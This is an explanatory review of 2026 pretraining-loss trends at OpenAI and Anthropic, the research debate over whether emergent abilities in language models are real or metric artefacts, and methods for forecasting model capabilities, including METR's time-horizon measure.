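METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI models, analysed the data two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, joined at the point that best fit the data, February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

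During the slow period, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, and dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3. The sevenfold ratio therefore compares 2026 with a period when loss was mostly flat. The faster decline cannot continue for long, because at 0.156 a year loss would reach zero in less than five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

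### Anthropic's losses since Claude 1

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own curve. The values below are again from 机器之心, which dates Fable 5.2 to September, although Anthropic released it on 9 November.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test text |
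|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are worth comparing. Anthropic's curve has no obvious kink among the released models. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at an annual rate of about 0.022 over the seven months from Mythos Preview to the November release of Fable 5.2.

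The sign of a speed-up comes from the unreleased models, whose loss fell by 0.013 between August and November. That is a rate of about 0.05 a year, but it is based on three models in three months. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

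### Delayed work, more compute and better methods

One explanation is based on the plateau at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that publicly known events account for most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model, code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the delayed improvements together and use computing capacity that it had not yet put into a pretraining run. gw estimated that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimated that the largest training runs took three or four months, so there was time for another one. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

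A rough calculation supports gw. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.149 in the roughly three years and eight months between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of 0.04 a year. At that level of loss, the simple law above predicts a fall of about 0.06 a year if compute grows fourfold each year and methods don't improve. This suggests that OpenAI fell well behind the expected pace and made up part of the shortfall in 2026. However, the exponent of 0.05 comes from 2020 measurements on web text, and the right value for OpenAI's code could be quite different.

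Delays at OpenAI cannot explain a speed-up at Anthropic, if there was one. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that rapid progress in methods now accounts for most of the growth in what models can do. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which makes scale a less likely cause.

If better methods are the main cause, their faster arrival also needs explaining. An earlier METR assessment estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's speedup in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company has good reason to buy more of it when its researchers become more productive.

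Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to the product of research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, raises the rate by 46%, and doubling both labour and compute doubles it. Research compute is what a company uses for experiments, which C leaves out, so more of it could make methods improve faster even if the final training runs stayed the same size.

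Two kinds of data would help separate these causes. Raschka asks for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would be enough to explain their lower loss. If they fell below it, OpenAI's methods must have improved. Davidson wants companies to publish how their new methods perform with the previous year's compute. Neither kind of data would show whether AI or human researchers found the improvements. Pachocki thinks the pace could increase again, with a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027.

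### Doubts about the measurement

All of these explanations depend on the reported fall in loss being real. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and raises two technical problems with the data.

One factor is a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about twice the vocabulary, with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. If they don't, and the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 on the old scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91.

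An uncorrected tokenizer switch could therefore hide real progress before 2026 and make METR's ratio too high. It could not cause the later fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again, to one with shorter tokens.

The other problem is the small amount of held-out code, which OpenAI acknowledges. This affects the exact loss values more than the trend. Every model predicts the same passages, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses and mostly cancels out in comparisons between models. Chance is also unlikely to explain a fall that continues over several models in a row. The trend could still be misleading if the sample happened to contain a lot of some type of code that only the newer models had trained heavily on.

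Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, links to a post by Ord for a related but more specific objection. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers now emphasize code more in training. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, even if it has not improved on anything else. Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores for a similar reason, since loss on a fixed text is not a fair measure when the training text varies.

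Ivanov's own study gives some evidence against the objection. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models' training data and adjusting for their different tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated. Ivanov's estimate of how quickly capability at a given loss rises over time was nearly the same whichever type of text was used to measure loss.

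So among open models, loss on code is a good guide to loss on other text. OpenAI's curve is therefore less likely to be mainly due to the test material. But Ivanov did not test OpenAI's closed models, whose training text may have shifted more sharply towards code. Measuring the same OpenAI models' losses on novels or news articles would be a much more direct check.

### Why capability scores show no break

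The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, has no kink at about the time of the kink in OpenAI's loss, and neither does a similar index from METR. This is puzzling because better prediction should make models more capable, which is why METR expected a kink in both indexes.

In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose an explanation based on two skills that vary between models. One is predicting text, and the other is using a long output well, for example by working through a problem in many steps before answering. The second can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI's o1 has the same base loss as GPT-4o, 0.904, but scores much higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

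The balance between the two skills has varied over time at OpenAI, according to the note. Mowshowitz similarly attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models. If pretraining became the main source of improvement in 2026, the indexes could have risen steadily while the loss first stayed flat and then fell. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

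## Why some abilities appear suddenly

An index that combines many benchmarks can rise steadily even when individual scores do not. On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, but larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers call such abilities emergent. They matter for safety because a developer could train a larger model that unexpectedly has a dangerous new skill. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed over whether these jumps are real changes in the models or effects of how people score them.

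### The 2022 definition

The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. On a chart of score against scale, performance stays close to chance up to some size and then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of the smaller models.

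One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did not show this rise until they reached 68 billion parameters.

Another example is MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, while the 7-billion-parameter versions of both scored roughly 25%, the same as guessing. These results are weaker evidence of a sudden change than they seem, because neither family had a model between 7 billion parameters and full size. Chinchilla and Gopher took 66 and 43 times as much compute, respectively, as their smaller versions, and steady improvement across that gap would have produced the same scores.

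These changes were hard to foresee. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance.

Wei and colleagues also classed 67 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200, as emergent. The size at which a task becomes possible can vary between models. On 14 of the tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training text and changes in design might explain this.

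### How a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a score. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and gives no partial credit, a model that gets each token right independently with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

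| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first three columns show steady improvement, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the first model could not do the task at all. A short test makes this mistake more likely. On 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% has a better than even chance of scoring zero.

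This calculation assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Software often picks the most likely token instead, and a correct token with a probability of 0.28 might rank first or third. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often the correct token ranks first, using 24 models from four families whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. The negative logarithm of this frequency fell as a power law in model size, with about as good a fit as for ordinary loss. Raising the frequency to the power of the answer's length again gives an S-shaped curve, so the argument also holds when software always picks the top token.

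But the formula also implies that the metric cannot be the whole explanation. To go from 10% to 90% success, a model has to cut its loss per token by a factor of about 22, however long the answer is. If the loss fell with Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, that would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as many parameters. For the rise to fit within a tenfold increase in size, the loss on that task's tokens has to fall with an exponent of about 1.3, many times faster than the average loss on text. A longer answer does not make the curve steeper on a logarithmic axis, although Yue and colleagues write that longer answers sharpen the transition. By their formula, a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models, which brings more of the flat part into view. An all-or-nothing metric can hide early progress on a task, but it does not explain why the loss on that task falls so much faster than the loss on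 text in general.

### Tests on arithmetic and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits and had to be exactly right, accuracy jumped with model size. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

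They also wrote more test questions so they could measure very low success rates. Even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. For these two tasks, there is strong evidence that the jump came from the metric and the short test.

For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published scores. Of the 39 metrics in use, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One gives a point only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice is the correct option. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of all BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. They add that with more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some apparent jumps could arise by chance.

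"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's outputs, which were public. The original score measured only whether the model's top choice was correct. When the paper replaced it with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared. The paper also deliberately produced new jumps in image networks that had been improving smoothly. For a network that compressed and rebuilt pictures, it did this by counting only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

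The paper's limitations section says that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Some of the publicity around the paper was less cautious. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Thresholds in loss

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. They tried metrics that give partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks in which a model writes out its answer, and the jumps remained. They also measured the loss on the correct answers to six emergent tasks. This loss fell steadily with model size, even among models that scored no better than chance, which supports Schaeffer's view that small models improve before their scores show it. But on the multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models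 gave fewer extreme probabilities to any option. The losses on correct and incorrect answers separated only at a certain size, and accuracy rose at about the same point.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested copies saved during training on twelve benchmarks. Scores on eight of these improved steadily from the start. On the other four, the models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then the scores climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues expected harder tasks to behave this way, but did not expect all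 four to have nearly the same threshold.

The results for all three sizes lay on the same curve. A smaller model with more training did as well as a larger one with the same loss, so the threshold belongs to loss and only indirectly to size. If the amount of text is fixed and the loss follows L = E + (N₀/N)ᵃ, where N₀ is a constant, a threshold at a loss of T corresponds to a model size of

N = N₀ / (T − E)^(1/a)

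Training on more or better text lowers a model's loss at any given size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. This would explain why Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU.

Du and colleagues then repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve before that point, as Schaeffer and colleagues had found with LaMDA, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning the task, by becoming less overconfident. Suppose a model that knows nothing puts a probability of 0.7 on one of four options at random and 0.1 on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it instead gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75. The Brier scores before the threshold were no better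 than this, which weakens the LaMDA result.

The value of 2.2 applies only to the tokenizer and text that Du and colleagues used, so it is little help in interpreting the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Du and colleagues tested only dense models of a similar design. They note that later training on instructions can raise scores on some of the same benchmarks, and that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

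### When partial credit is worth little

Smooth progress on a finer metric does not always matter to the person using the model. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. In the ten-token example, the model with 90% accuracy per token makes one mistake per answer on average, yet nearly two-thirds of its answers are wrong. For someone who needs the whole answer to be correct, the rise from 0.6% to 90% is a real change in what the model can do.

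Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgements of quality also have thresholds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, which the mathematics of a metric cannot settle. For dangerous abilities, a regulator may care about the all-or-nothing score, because a set of instructions for an attack may be useless until every step works. The finer metric would still be useful as an early warning.

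### Abrupt changes inside networks

Some changes happen suddenly in the network itself, regardless of which metric is used. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. An attention head is one of the parallel units that relate a token to earlier ones. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Elena Marsh" once and the name "Elena" appears again, the head makes "Marsh" more likely.

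In the Anthropic experiments, these heads formed within a short period early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, and there was a small bump in the loss curve. Models with only one layer did not form such heads, because the mechanism needs one head to pass information to another in a later layer.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar limit in a retrieval problem, which a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. That minimum rises with the difficulty of the problem. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that every jump comes from the metric. The problem is artificial, though, so it does not show that the jumps in MMLU or arithmetic happened for this reason.

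In another abrupt change, called grokking, a small network first memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later learns to solve those too. Such a change can be hard to see in the loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Its output changed quite quickly from fragments to recognizable words, with no obvious break in the loss curve.

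### Skills learned one at a time

Smooth overall improvement can be the sum of many abrupt gains. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills, which they called quanta. Schaeffer and colleagues described this as a very interesting hypothesis that could explain emergence.

Suppose the kth most common skill is needed in a share of the text proportional to k to the power −(1 + a). The network learns the most common skills first, and the number it can learn, n, is proportional to its size. The loss above the floor comes from the skills it has not learned. Their combined frequency is roughly proportional to n to the power −a, so the loss follows a power law even though the network learns each skill in one step.

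With a = 0.34, a network that has learned 1,000 skills removes about 0.03% of its excess loss by learning one more. This change would be too small to notice on a loss curve, but the score on a test of that one skill could rise from chance to nearly perfect. A task that needs several skills becomes possible only when the network has learned the rarest of them. This may also explain why the loss on one task can fall so much faster than the average loss. It is still unclear whether real text divides into separate skills this way.

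Huang and colleagues, who found that only larger models learned rare and complex tasks, later explained the order of learning more exactly. They analysed a simplified network trained on a mixture of tasks, each made up of features, or patterns that help to produce the right answer. They proved that a network with room for N features performs best when it keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a feature's task multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. For example, a feature with a strength of 0.5 in a task that makes up 1% of the training data has a utility of 0.005. The network keeps this feature only if it has room left after all the features with higher utility. A complex task depends on many weak features, so a small network may drop most of them even if the task is fairly common.

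Researchers added tasks to the training text of their language models. In one, the model had to learn a hidden order among 100 tokens from examples and say which of two tokens came first. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing. Models learned this task and similar ones from ordinary text in order of frequency, the most frequent first.

More training does not necessarily help a small model catch up. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task from their simplified network for as many as 1,280 steps, then presented all the missed examples at once, so that the total number of examples stayed the same. Small networks learned something from each burst but lost it before the next, while larger ones kept part of it and built on it. Long gaps between examples also led to a higher loss on the task in the language models.

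The small networks in the simplified experiments had the capacity to learn every task, but they failed on rare tasks because common ones competed for the same parameters. Training on more examples of a rare task could therefore sometimes replace making the model larger. Huang and colleagues do not present this competition as a complete explanation of scaling, and they did not test the idea on models above 4 billion parameters.

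### Chance differences between training runs

The skill-by-skill account implies that every network of a given size learns much the same things. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance also affects what a network learns. Every training run has a seed, a number that determines the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. At each size, the researchers trained 200 small networks that differed only in their seeds. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

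At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, as some networks could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded and the average accuracy both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Large models are so expensive that developers usually train only one at each size. Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% across four increasing sizes. A series with one model at each size might go from failure to success at the second size or the fourth, and either would look like a threshold. With the same task and training data, Zhao and colleagues could pick some seeds that gave a smooth curve and others that gave a sudden jump.

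The two groups also appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the metric did not create the split. There was also a real minimum size, since successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, but most networks did not succeed until they were larger. An ability can therefore first appear in a single series of models at a size well above the smallest that could learn it.

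To study a real language model with a manageable amount of computation, Zhao and colleagues used the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, using 80 different seeds, and trained the resulting copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

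The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, while the ordinary training loss of the same 80 copies formed a single smooth cluster. This is direct evidence that a smooth overall loss can hide an abrupt difference in one ability. It also suggests that part of the sudden gain on MMLU comes from models learning to give a valid answer, which is a poor measure of their knowledge of history or law. Format is probably not the full explanation, because Du and colleagues found steady progress from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

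Larger models can also apply a rule more consistently without learning the correct rule more reliably. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

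Researchers don't know how much of this applies to the largest models. Resetting two parts of a trained model changes it much less than repeating its whole pretraining would, and no one has trained dozens of copies of a model the size of GPT-3.

### Facts and definitions

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent", so researchers can agree on every measurement and still describe it differently. Wei and colleagues' definition covers GPT-3's four-digit addition, because small models almost never gave the right sum and the largest one often did. Schaeffer and colleagues reserve the word for sharp and unpredictable changes in the outputs themselves, which excludes this case because the digits became steadily more accurate. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language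 Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows continuous progress.

Other parts of the dispute are about facts, and the evidence settles some of them. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an all-or-nothing metric and a short test can make steady progress look like a jump, and that this happened with GPT-3's arithmetic. They have not shown that it happened with every task on the 2022 list. Du and colleagues showed that scores on some benchmarks stay at chance while loss falls over a long range, even on a suitable continuous metric. But the scores then rose gradually in their experiments, which supports a threshold more than a sudden jump.

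*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests a stricter standard, by which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds under different metrics, prompts and subsets of the test, and if someone can identify the mechanism behind it. Induction heads and the retrieval problem come closest to meeting this standard, and both involve simple operations that researchers can trace inside a network. No one has identified a comparable mechanism for the broader abilities that concern regulators, such as writing software or planning an attack.

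The disagreement that matters most in practice is over how well sudden abilities can be predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues expect continuous metrics to make abilities easier to forecast. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on their six tasks improved steadily below the threshold, but they could not use it to predict where the threshold would be.

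## Predicting which abilities the next model will have

Researchers have tried several ways to forecast a model's score on a task before the model is trained. These methods work on some tasks and over a limited range of compute. Average scores across many tasks have been easier to forecast, though even their growth has sped up unexpectedly.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI forecast how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged it over a group of problems, and fitted a power law in compute:

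average of −log(pass rate) = a·C⁻ᵏ

Using the logarithm of the pass rate makes progress visible while success is still rare. Suppose that for one problem, each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. A pass rate of 0.01% then rises to 1% after the first increase, and to 10%, 32% and 56% after the next three. A test with only a few attempts would not detect the rise from 0.01% to 1%.

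OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fitted the curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for one group of 23 problems was close, and the forecasts for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method only works for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't predict abilities that small models lack completely.

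The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task, "hindsight neglect", on which extrapolation would have failed. It comes from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. A typical question describes someone who accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and then happens to win. The task is to judge whether accepting the bet was the right decision. The correct answer is no, but among earlier models, the larger ones more often gave the answer that matched the outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend and did very well, whereas extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted an even lower score.

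### From compute to loss to score

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two stages. Meta trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and measured their loss on the correct answers. One curve related this loss to compute, and a second, S-shaped curve related the loss to the percentage of questions answered correctly. Meta used the first curve to predict the large model's loss from its compute, then the second to predict its score from that loss.

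The forecast was only slightly too low, although the large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. However, Meta also fitted the second curve to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so this stage extrapolated to only about 45 times the compute of the largest existing model. The method cannot predict when the score will start to rise unless some models already score above chance, because the position of the S-curve cannot be estimated without them.

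The second stage can also magnify errors from the first. Take a four-option test on which accuracy follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 1)))

where L is the loss on the correct answers and the constants are invented. At a loss of 1.0, halfway up the curve, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. At a loss of 0.7, near the top, the same error changes it by less than 1 point. Forecasts are therefore least certain where a score is rising fastest.

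Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a similar method on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used to train the large ones. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predicted accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The forecasts were worse for tasks where scores fluctuated more between copies of a model saved during training.

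### Forecasts from public models and from fine-tuning

Training a series of small models is expensive for anyone outside a large company. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided this expense in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by using the published scores of about a hundred existing models. They found that three underlying numbers per model account for about 97% of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. Within a family of models, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families get more from the same compute than others.

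"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" forecasts a model's score on a new task from its scores on other tests. It fits an S-curve to the results of weaker models, then applies that curve to stronger ones. Several tasks on the 2022 list of emergent abilities followed smooth curves. The method also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict accurately how well it would perform as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps. But the method needs some scores from the new model itself, or a model family whose efficiency is already known. It is better at predicting one ability from others than at predicting the performance of a model with a new training recipe.

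In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took small models that scored at chance on a task and trained each one further on examples of it. With enough examples, models could do the task at a smaller scale than they otherwise would. The researchers measured how this threshold scale changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to estimate the threshold for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

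They tested this on four benchmarks with known thresholds. In the best cases, they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, this gives about one year's warning. The method also needs training examples, so forecasting a dangerous ability means teaching it to a small model.

| Forecast | Input | Reach in compute | Result |
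|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding problems | Pass rates of smaller models | 1,000 times | Close, but too high for the easiest problems |
| Meta, science questions | Losses and scores of smaller models | 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Losses and scores of smaller models | At least 100 times | Within 2 points on four tasks |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores of about 100 public models | From weaker public models to stronger ones | Accurate for GPT-4 as an agent |
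| Snell and colleagues | Small models trained on the task | Up to 4 times | Accurate in some cases |

### Why single scores are hard to predict

The successes in the table come from tasks that the researchers chose, and predictions look less reliable in a broader survey. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a simple scaling law closely on only 39% of them. On others, scores got worse with scale, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. Some of the failures may have occurred only because the models were too small to do the task, but a forecaster working with small models has the same problem.

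Multiple-choice tests pose a separate difficulty. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families and twelve such benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that each step in the calculation from the loss on the correct answer to the final score weakened the link with compute, mainly because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options.

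For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong one 0.01, with nearly all the rest going to words that are not options. It gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct option 0.30 and the wrong one 0.40. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 1.2, but it now gets the question wrong. A good forecast therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one.

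Errors like these partly cancel in an average. If forecasts for 46 tasks each miss by 5 points and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average score misses by only about 0.7 points. This is one reason to track broad measures of ability instead of single tests.

### Time horizons

The best-known broad measure comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of largely software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which success falls to 50%. A simple version of the curve is

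success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets the steepness. With b = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. The model itself may take much less time.

Progress on this measure has sped up. The original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the LessWrong user ryan_greenblatt (2025), put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but found faster progress without a very large jump. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving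 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 110 days, or 3.6 months. Horizons grow about tenfold a year at that rate, compared with 3.3-fold when they doubled every seven months.

The change makes a large difference to forecasts. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about seven hours after 20 months, but Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

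In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March the guess already seemed much too low to Cotra, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's median, although the tasks had changed in the meantime.

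That March estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which shows how uncertain the measure becomes for strong models. There were few long tasks, and the best models solved most of them. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks were included.

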